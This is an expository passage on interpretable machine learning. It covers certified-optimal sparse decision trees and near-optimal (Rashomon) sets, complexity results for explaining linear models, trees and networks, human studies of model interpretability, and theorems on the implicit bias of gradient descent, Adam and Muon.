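### Speed and the comparison of January 2026

Some later work gives up part of the proof of optimality to run faster. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) narrows GOSDT's search with guesses taken from an ensemble of small trees, but a wrong guess can exclude the true optimum. On the recidivism data and a credit dataset, the narrowed search generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), cited in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), also aims for trees that are only close to optimal.

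Other recent work extends exact methods to more kinds of problem. *RS-ORT* (2025) applies branch and bound to regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) handles features that take many values, such as income, with a search that can return a usable tree whenever the user interrupts it.

An independent comparison by Billa and colleagues in January 2026 included the version of GOSDT with guesses. Across 79 datasets with two classes, GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the standard greedy algorithm but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. The greedy trees were only slightly more accurate.

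GOSDT's optimality did not guarantee better accuracy in this comparison, and its trees were no more accurate. GOSDT minimises training error plus a penalty of λ per leaf, while Billa and colleagues scored the trees on held-out data by F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. They also never set λ below 0.01, so every extra leaf had to remove at least one percentage point of training error. That setting probably explains some of the difference in size, and perhaps the slight loss in accuracy.

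### The near-optimal set

A certificate proves that no tree is better, but many others may be almost as good. The near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the best, where ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses.

Xin and colleagues adapted GOSDT into TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists this whole set. GOSDT discards a group of trees when a lower bound shows that the group can't contain the best tree. TreeFARMS discards the group only if the bound is above the tolerance, and it stores each shared subtree only once. With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, it found about 100 million trees for Monk 2 in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones. Most of the trees from the sampling and greedy methods that Xin and colleagues tried were outside the near-optimal set.

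For the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set contains about 10¹² trees, but many are noticeably worse than the best one. For example, if the best tree had four leaves and an error of 33%, its objective would be 0.35, and the tolerance would admit four-leaf trees with errors of up to 38%. Other trees differ only in form. In the three-feature example, testing x₂ before x₁ gives a different tree that makes exactly the same predictions.

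Even so, the set of near-optimal trees is so large that the optimal tree is weak evidence of how the outcome depends on the inputs. If one tree splits on age and another, with three more errors in 7,000, splits on employment, the certificate correctly shows that the first is better. But a difference of three errors is no reason to believe that age matters and employment doesn't.

An analyst can instead look for what all the good trees have in common. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's importance across the near-optimal set, from the tree that relies on it least to the one that relies on it most. Xin and colleagues computed this range on survey data about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features recording how often a person goes to bars had by far the highest minimum importance, so every good tree relied on them. On the COMPAS data, features about prior offences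 had a high maximum importance, which shows only that some good trees rely on them heavily.

A relevant feature can have a low minimum. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes the forerunner of GOSDT, notes that highly correlated features can replace each other with little change in accuracy. If two features are near-duplicates, each can be left out of some good tree, so both may have a minimum near zero even though every good tree needs one or the other. A feature that every good tree uses may not cause the outcome. Angelino and colleagues say their models are for prediction only and unsuitable for making policy, partly because they are not causal.

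The near-optimal set also helps with a question that influence functions can't answer for trees, because trees have no derivatives: how would the best model change without certain examples? Removing k of n examples changes any tree's error rate by at most k/n, so it can change the gap between two trees by at most 2k/n. The new best tree must therefore already be in the near-optimal set if

ε ≥ 2k / (n × best objective)

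If the best objective is 0.35 and the analyst removes 1% of the examples, a tolerance of 6% is enough for the list to include the new optimum. The analyst can find it by rescoring the listed trees, without another search. In tests on another coupon survey, most good trees remained good after such a removal, although the best one sometimes changed.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin, who co-authored the papers on CORELS, GOSDT and TreeFARMS, argued in a 2019 article that people should base high-stakes decisions on interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, models whose workings nobody can follow. Drawing on that article, Billa and colleagues argue that explanations added after training are approximations that may misrepresent how a model reached its decision, whereas a model that people can read shows exactly how it did so. In medicine, lending or criminal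 justice, a wrong explanation could hide a fault that someone needs to find.

The recidivism result is evidence, at least for those data, against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Large sets of near-optimal models also support Rudin's case, since a set with many different models is more likely to include one that is simple or fair.

A proof of optimality is relative to choices that people make before the search begins. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five, and combined at most two features in each condition. Their certificate covers only lists built from the resulting 122 or so conditions, and a different grouping of ages might allow a better list. Lin and colleagues proved that a common way of preparing data, which forbids thresholds between neighbouring examples of the same class, can also exclude the most accurate tree. On a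 dataset they constructed with two features, it lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Software can certify either figure as optimal, depending on which thresholds it is allowed to use. The optimal tree also depends on the objective. On one dataset, Xin and colleagues found that the optimal tree for ordinary accuracy was a single leaf that predicted "yes" for everyone, while the optimal tree for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, had six leaves.

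The amount of computation the search needs also limits where certificates are available. Lin and colleagues report that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of examples but works best with a small or medium number of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists faster optimisation of sparse trees as an open challenge, with the speed of CART as the goal. A short greedy tree is just as readable as a certified one of the same size, so these limits are a weaker objection to Rudin's argument than they may appear. The proof matters when someone wants to know whether a simpler or more accurate tree exists.

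The evidence also comes mostly from tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or the number of prior offences. Billa and colleagues used only tabular data and compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results don't measure how much accuracy a black box would have added. In a photograph, the raw features are the brightness values of individual pixels. A small tree that tests a few of those pixels could be provably optimal and easy to work through by hand, but a reader might still not know what it was detecting.

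## Tests of whether simple models are easier to analyse

Researchers can test Shen's claim that some guarantees make a model easier to analyse. They can prove how much computation it takes to answer a precise question about a model, or give people different models and measure what they can do with them. They have done both, mostly to compare types of model rather than types of guarantee, and the results only partly support the idea that simple models are easier to analyse.

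### Questions about a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied classifiers whose inputs are all yes-or-no features. They asked how hard it is to answer questions such as these:

- Smallest change: how few features would have to change to give a different decision?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are?
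- Counting: if some features are fixed, how many settings of the others lead to a yes?

A person whom a lender has refused might ask for the smallest change, and the lender might offer a sufficient reason as its explanation.

For any such question, Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type is in an easier complexity class. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm of this kind, and most theorists think none exists, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample showing that the answer is no, but there may be no quick way to prove a yes. Theorists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even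 checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete. In a #P-complete problem, the task is to count the solutions, which can be much harder than finding one.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
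| Counting | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier to analyse than linear classifiers or decision trees, and they are usually harder. Neither linear classifiers nor decision trees are easier than the other on every question.

Suppose a linear classifier gives four features weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and accepts applicants whose total is at least 6. An applicant with all four scores 11. Removing the features in order of weight lowers the total to 6 and then to 3, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is two features. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep the heaviest features and assume the applicant lacks the rest. The first feature alone isn't enough, but the first two total 8, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. Taking the heaviest features first always works because each feature adds the same amount to the total whatever the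 others are.

In a tree, the effect of a feature can depend on the others. Suppose a tree first splits on whether an applicant has a job. Applicants with a job are refused only if they have debts and no savings, while applicants without a job are refused if they have no savings. To find the smallest change that would get an applicant with a job, savings and no debts refused, we compare the applicant with each of the two refusal leaves and count the features that would have to change. Each leaf requires two changes, so the smallest change is two features. This is quick even in a large tree, because we can consider the leaves one at a time.

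To rule out every refusal leaf, a sufficient reason must include, for each one, at least one feature on which the applicant differs from the path to that leaf. Savings rules out both leaves here, so the smallest reason is "has savings". In a larger tree, the feature that rules out the most leaves may not belong to the smallest set, and there can be too many sets to try. With 50 features, there are about ten billion sets of ten. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for trees by translating a known hard problem about graphs into it.

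Counting is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a known number of inputs, and we can add these up. For a linear classifier, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues also showed that this is quick when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for any weights. The difference between trees and linear classifiers is therefore smaller in practice than it appears in the table. For networks, no fast algorithm can approximate the count under standard assumptions.

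The hardness results for networks apply even to those with only a few layers, so they don't show that depth makes networks harder to analyse. Using a finer theory of complexity, Barceló and colleagues found that the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder to find in 36-layer networks than in 6-layer ones. This result assumes limited numerical precision and a widely held conjecture about complexity classes.

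### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs. They call a set of features globally sufficient if the values of those features determine the decision for every input. They proved that each model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, consisting of the features that can change the decision for at least one input.

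A single decision can have many minimal reasons. In the loan tree, "has savings" is one and "has a job and no debts" is another, since no condition can be removed from either. An algorithm that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time could end with either reason, depending on the order. The number of minimal reasons can also grow exponentially with the number of features. If a classifier says yes when at least 11 of 21 features are present, an applicant with all 21 has 352,716 minimal reasons. This classifier is simple, linear with equal weights, yet two analysts could give correct lists of 11 features that have only one feature in common.

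The global question is easier for trees and networks because there is only one minimal set to find. For trees, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for one decision but in P for the whole model. For networks, the same problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for one decision and coNP-complete for the whole model. A verification program, which proves properties of networks, could find a network's global set in about one run per feature, but it may need exponentially many runs to find the smallest sufficient set for one decision.

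For linear classifiers, the global question is the harder of the two and is coNP-complete. In the example with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the last feature can change a decision because the others can total exactly 5, one short of the threshold of 6. If the threshold were 5, the last feature could never matter, because no combination of 5, 3 and 2 totals 4. A nonzero weight therefore doesn't show that a feature ever affects a decision. With many weights, checking whether it does can mean searching through a vast number of combinations.

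Bassan and colleagues see this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, which seems too strong. The difficulty comes from the threshold and from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can quickly list the totals they can reach. Linear regression has no threshold, so any feature with a nonzero coefficient can change the output, and the question is trivial.

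### Later results and the role of guarantees

Allowing a reason to have exceptions can make a minimal one much harder to find. A lender, for example, might accept a reason that leads to the same decision in 95% of cases instead of all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding a minimal reason of this kind, in the sense that no smaller part of it would be enough, is NP-hard even for decision trees. When the reason must hold in every case, an algorithm can find a minimal one quickly by dropping features one at a time. That method can fail when exceptions are allowed, because fixing an extra feature sometimes makes the decision less likely.

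*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) extends this work to rule lists, rule sets and ensembles. It finds that some explanations are prohibitively hard to compute even for models usually called interpretable, while others can be computed efficiently under certain conditions.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only part of the input. If each small network receives even a fixed number of interacting features, finding the smallest sufficient reason can be as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network, despite the guaranteed additive structure. The problem can become tractable again if few features interact.

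None of these results depends on how the model was trained. A max-margin classifier and a classifier trained with the perceptron algorithm are both linear, so the same complexity results apply to both. Similarly, proving that a decision tree is optimal doesn't make its smallest sufficient reasons easier to find.

Limiting a model's size makes it easier to analyse. If the lasso keeps 8 of 500 features, only 256 subsets of those 8 need checking, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for any decision based on the model almost instantly. This supports Shen's claim for sparse models, though the benefit comes from the sparsity of the finished model, not from a proof that the algorithm would produce it. Complexity classes describe how worst-case difficulty grows with model size, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these classes may be a poor guide to particular models in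 practice. They also don't claim to measure what people understand.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models used between two and five made-up features. After calculating an output, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the new output without redoing the full calculation. The analysis included the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried.

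| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would answer either question alone correctly half the time. On the changed input, participants given the network did not do statistically significantly better than chance. A computer could immediately answer any of Barceló and colleagues' questions about such a small network, so a task's difficulty for a computer can be very different from its difficulty for a person.

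Trees had an advantage over logistic regression partly because of how the researchers presented the two models. People could follow a tree by tracing a path through a diagram, but for logistic regression they had to multiply, add and then apply a formula with an exponent. This last step was unnecessary, because checking whether the total was positive would have given the same answer.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy also fell for trees but showed no clear trend for the other models. Simulating the network sometimes took more than half an hour.

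In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at what slows people down. They wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing an observation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis, mainly because they excluded those who failed practice questions.

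Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out these combinations instead of naming them. This is a problem for attempts to make a model readable by breaking it into named parts, though Lage and colleagues suggest that better highlighting might remove the difference. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

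None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. Questions about a changed observation were harder in almost every comparison, and participants got them wrong more often than questions that asked them to work out a recommendation. Lage and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the number of features or rules is an incomplete measure of how hard a model is to use, because the number of new ideas and the question someone wants to answer also matter.

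Human studies are expensive to scale up, so some researchers now use language models in place of the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these simulators can succeed without using the explanations. If a language model can predict the answer from the input alone, a high score is no evidence that the explanation helped.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

The most informative experiments come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, they asked members of the public to estimate the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The simpler version was

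price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used six more features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The first experiment had 1,250 people in five groups of about 250. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with either its weights shown or only its predictions, and the fifth saw no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every flat, and the two models' predictions for the ordinary flats were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups with a model should therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

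After practising on ten flats, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two weights guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the other groups. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

This did not lead them to make better use of the model. On the ten ordinary flats, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than were the estimates of people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because on average it was more accurate than the participants who adjusted its predictions. Participants with a model were still much more accurate than those without one.

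The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models valued it at about $1.5 million. It had no sale price, so calling that valuation a mistake is a judgement, but a reasonable one.

On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not. On the two-bathroom flat, the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the prediction, but people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the actual price. People with no model did better on that flat than people with one.

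The later experiments tested possible explanations. All four included the three-bathroom flat, so we can compare the effect of showing the weights across experiments. The last column gives the approximate size of this effect, calculated from the published test statistics. Positive numbers mean that people stayed closer to the model's prediction when the weights were shown.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect, in standard deviations |
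|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before seeing the model | 0 |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | 0.4 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms | 0 |

The effect is smaller than the improvement in guessing the model's predictions, but it appeared in three separate groups of participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout, and that people who had just calculated a high prediction may have anchored on it. Such anchoring can't fully explain the effect, because it persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to calculate the prediction.

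The warning improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the weights. For an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it reduced the effect of showing the weights from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the remaining difference was not significant. But the warning told people exactly what to look at, and a real system would first have to detect that a case was unusual.

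In the first two experiments, people who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, deviated most from them on ordinary flats and made the largest errors about prices. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. The model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have led some people to distrust it.

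Working out what a model will predict is therefore different from judging when it is wrong. Anyone with the formula can calculate the predicted price of $1,516,000 for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Recognising that this is too high requires knowing that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom flat, a fact about housing that isn't in the model's weights. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, a 2023 paper on models that are readable by design, similarly calls small models inherently interpretable only "given relevant technical and domain knowledge".

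People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In the experiments in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants generally understood what explanations stated but had trouble recognising what the explanations left unspecified. They understood less when shown the model's full structure than when shown a chart of feature importance, but were also less likely to be misled.

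Visible weights still helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the unusual flats. They noticed that the model would add $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had, and they point out that such failures would have been harder to find with a black box. Unlike the participants, they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, and they could choose any flat they liked.

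## Which solutions gradient descent reaches in neural networks

A neural network usually has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the data perfectly yet give different predictions on new inputs. The optimiser, rather than the loss, determines which of these settings training reaches, an effect researchers call implicit bias. In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting point. In classifiers it tends towards a large margin, though the theorems for networks are weaker than those for support vector machines.

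### Logistic regression and the max-margin direction

A linear classifier with no constant term gives each input x the score w · x. Logistic regression trains it with the loss log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y(w · x) and y = ±1 is the label, so q is positive when the classifier is right. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w makes every q larger and the loss smaller. No finite w minimizes the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so the question is whether that direction converges.

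Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution, the shortest vector with yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size, although neither the margin nor the norm appears in the loss.

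The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss e^(−q), which behaves like the logistic loss when q is large. Each step moves the weights in the direction

Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢxᵢ

Suppose the closest example has q = 10 and another has q = 20. The closest one then has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight in the sum. When w has doubled in length, the values are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually almost all the movement comes from the closest examples, so w becomes a positive combination of them, as the KKT conditions for a support vector machine require.

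Gradient descent on the logistic loss always tends to the max-margin direction, (1, 1), for the two examples whose order affected the perceptron's result. Two engineers using different seeds should therefore eventually get the same classifier.

Gradient descent can take a very long time to approach the max-margin direction. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically falls only like 1/log t. Suppose the only example is (1, 0), with label +1, and training starts from w = (0, 1) with the exponential loss and a step size of 1. Every step is along (1, 0), so the second weight stays at 1 while the first grows like log t. After a million steps, the loss is about one millionth, but w is about (13.8, 1), still about 4° from the max-margin direction. Halving that angle takes about a trillion steps.

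The limit can also differ from an ordinary support vector machine if the model has a constant term. Training the constant b like any other weight leads to the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas a support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖². With one feature, a positive example at 4 and a negative one at −1, the support vector machine puts the boundary halfway, at 1.5. Gradient descent tends to w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which puts the boundary at 1.

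Soudry and colleagues also used the theorem to interpret how a real network trains, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case. They trained a convolutional network on small colour photographs for 4,000 passes. Between pass 50 and the end, the loss on validation images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the share of those images it misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This is normal in the linear theory, because growing weights make the model more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. The experiment is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy. Most of the improvement came by pass 400, when the training error had recently fallen to 0.07%, and the next 3,600 passes lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

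### Homogeneous networks

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A small ReLU network might compute v · max(0, w · x). Multiplying both v and w by c > 0 multiplies the output by c², so this network is homogeneous of degree 2. A ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms is homogeneous of degree L.

As in the linear case, the length of the weight vector θ affects only the scale of the output, f(θ; x). We can remove that scale by dividing the smallest value of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) by ‖θ‖ᴸ, which gives the normalised margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens to it once the training loss is low enough to ensure that every training example is classified correctly. They proved that a smoothed version,

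log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

never decreases from then on. It differs from the true normalised margin by an amount that vanishes as the weights grow.

Their proof separates the motion of θ into growth in length and change in direction. Any change in direction raises the smoothed margin, which has an upper limit, so the direction must at times become almost still relative to the growth in length. At those times the gradient is nearly parallel to θ itself. In the limit, after rescaling, the weights satisfy

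θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ can be positive only for examples on the margin. These are the KKT conditions for minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1, the network version of the hard-margin problem.

Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the weights circles forever, but they left open whether the weights of an ordinary network could keep circling between several KKT points. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that the direction of the weights travels only a finite distance and therefore converges. The network's predictions also converge, apart from their scale.

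Saliency maps use gradients to show which parts of an input most affect the output. If the gradients kept changing direction during training, a map could depend on when training stopped. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the gradients settle on a direction if they vary smoothly enough with the weights, a condition that excludes ordinary ReLU networks. A stable map may still be a poor explanation of the model.

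Convergence is slow here too. Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes at a constant learning rate, and the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### KKT points that do not maximise the margin

For a support vector machine, any solution that meets the KKT conditions has the widest possible margin. A neural network's constraints are not convex, so a solution can meet the conditions without having the widest margin, even among nearby solutions. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient descent can end at such a solution. Like most work in this area, their analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

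Their example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second unit is active on neither. The second unit has zero gradient, so its weights never change. Training then converges in direction to a network in which the second unit's weights are negligible. When this network is rescaled so that both inputs score exactly 1, the first unit has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, which gives ‖θ‖² = 8.

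Using one unit for each input would be much more efficient. It also gives both inputs a score of 1, but ‖θ‖² is only about 3.9, so the normalised margin is roughly twice as large. Gradient descent can't find this solution because the gradient never pushes it towards using the second unit. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions makes the gap between the two margins as large as we like.

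This failure can occur from a range of starting points, but it is uncommon in this example. If each unit's starting direction is uniformly random and its output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, about 0.6% of runs begin in the required arrangement. A wider network would probably avoid this failure more often, since some unit is likely to be active on only one of the inputs.

Vardi and colleagues also found cases with stronger guarantees. In the table, a linear network is one without ReLUs, and every network meets Lyu and Li's conditions.

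| Network | What the limit must be |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network of any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear network without shared weights, if no hidden unit's input weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input from every training example in the limit | Local optimum |
| Other two-layer ReLU networks | KKT point |
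| Two-layer convolutional network | KKT point |

An analyst can check the conditions in the second and third rows after training, at least approximately. But even if a network has reached a local optimum, another run on the same data can reach a different one. So, unlike with ridge regression, a difference between two networks needn't come from their data or settings.

### Small starting weights and sparse solutions

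Diagonal linear networks are simple enough to show how the starting weights affect the result. They compute a linear function, β · x, in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. The smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² for a given βⱼ is 2|βⱼ|, so keeping the Euclidean norm of the weights small also keeps the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients small. The lasso penalizes the same ℓ1 norm, which favours sparse solutions.

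Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the scale of the starting weights determines which kind of solution such networks reach. A single training example is enough to see the effect. Let x = (1, 2), let the right answer be 2, and use squared error. Every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. The one with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). If each uⱼ starts at a and each vⱼ at 0, gradient flow gives these results:

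| Starting value a | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

The sparse solution arises because the gradient for uⱼ is proportional to vⱼ and vice versa, so the two weights make each other grow exponentially. The second feature is twice as large, so its weights grow at twice the exponential rate. When a is 0.001, u₂ has to grow a thousandfold before the model fits the data. By then u₁ has grown only about 22-fold, and the product u₁v₁ is still tiny. When a is 10, no weight has to move by more than 0.08, so the exponential growth never starts.

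In this example, a researcher could predict whether the model will be sparse from a number in the training script, even though the loss has no penalty. But this also means the data and the loss alone don't determine the model, so someone who knows only those two things can't tell whether the first feature's coefficient is 0.4 or nearly zero.

With the logistic loss, the scale of the starting weights has less effect in the long run, but the limit need not have the smallest ℓ1 norm. Vardi and colleagues took the same input, (1, 2), with the label +1, and started with u = v = (1, 0). Both weights for the second feature start at zero, so neither can make the other grow, and the network uses only the first feature. A score of 1 then requires β = (1, 0), although (0, ½) would achieve it with half the ℓ1 norm. They prove that the limit has the smallest ℓ1 norm if no hidden unit's weights vanish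 in the limit. That condition rules out this failure, but it also rules out solutions with zero coefficients, which are why diagonal networks interest people who want sparse models.

### Adam and Muon

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent. The most widely used alternative is Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It sets every singular value of the averaged gradient matrix to 1 while keeping the singular vectors, so the update is equally strong in each of those directions.

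These changes can lead to a different margin, because "largest margin" depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Suppose we train a linear classifier on one example, (2, 1), with label +1. The max-margin direction is (2, 1) under the Euclidean norm, but (1, 1) under the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight. The first classifier labels a new input (1, −1.5) positive, and the second labels it negative.

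Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam tends toward KKT points of the ℓ∞ margin problem. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For gradient descent with momentum, the norm remains Euclidean.

These results require a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLUs, and the direction of its weights must converge with a positive margin. Muon must compute its updates exactly, and Adam must omit ε, the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. The learning rate must also fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), or t^(−2/3) for a three-layer network. Many training runs use a rate that is constant or falls more slowly.

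In a second paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) examined Adam at those higher rates, considering learning rates proportional to t^α.

| Exponent α | Values for a three-layer network | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | ℓ∞ margin |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction settles with no zero entries |
| Above 1/L − ½ | Above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the run |

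The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers. For deep linear networks with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi proved that no measure of the weights, except a constant one, describes the limits of all such runs. For wider linear networks, they proved that no convex measure does, which rules out every squared norm.

This happens because, at these rates, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than Adam's running average discounts old ones, so large gradients from early in training continue to affect the average. The ratios between different weights' averages then settle at values that depend on the starting point. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum in which each weight has its own fixed step size. On some two-example datasets, changing only the starting weights can move the limit direction anywhere within a region.

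We can still describe the result after training. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 images of digits and estimated the weighting from Adam's final averages. With a constant learning rate, the run that supplied the weighting had a larger weighted margin than the runs from four other seeds, as the theory predicts. An analyst with the saved optimiser state could therefore work out roughly which margin a particular run was increasing, but nobody can know the weighting until the run is over.

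As the gradients shrink, the small constant ε eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update. Adam should then behave like gradient descent and favour the ordinary Euclidean margin. In the digit experiments with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the networks began to move that way late in training, but the differences between learning-rate schedules lasted until the end. The limit of infinite training can therefore be a poor description of the network that a finite run produces.

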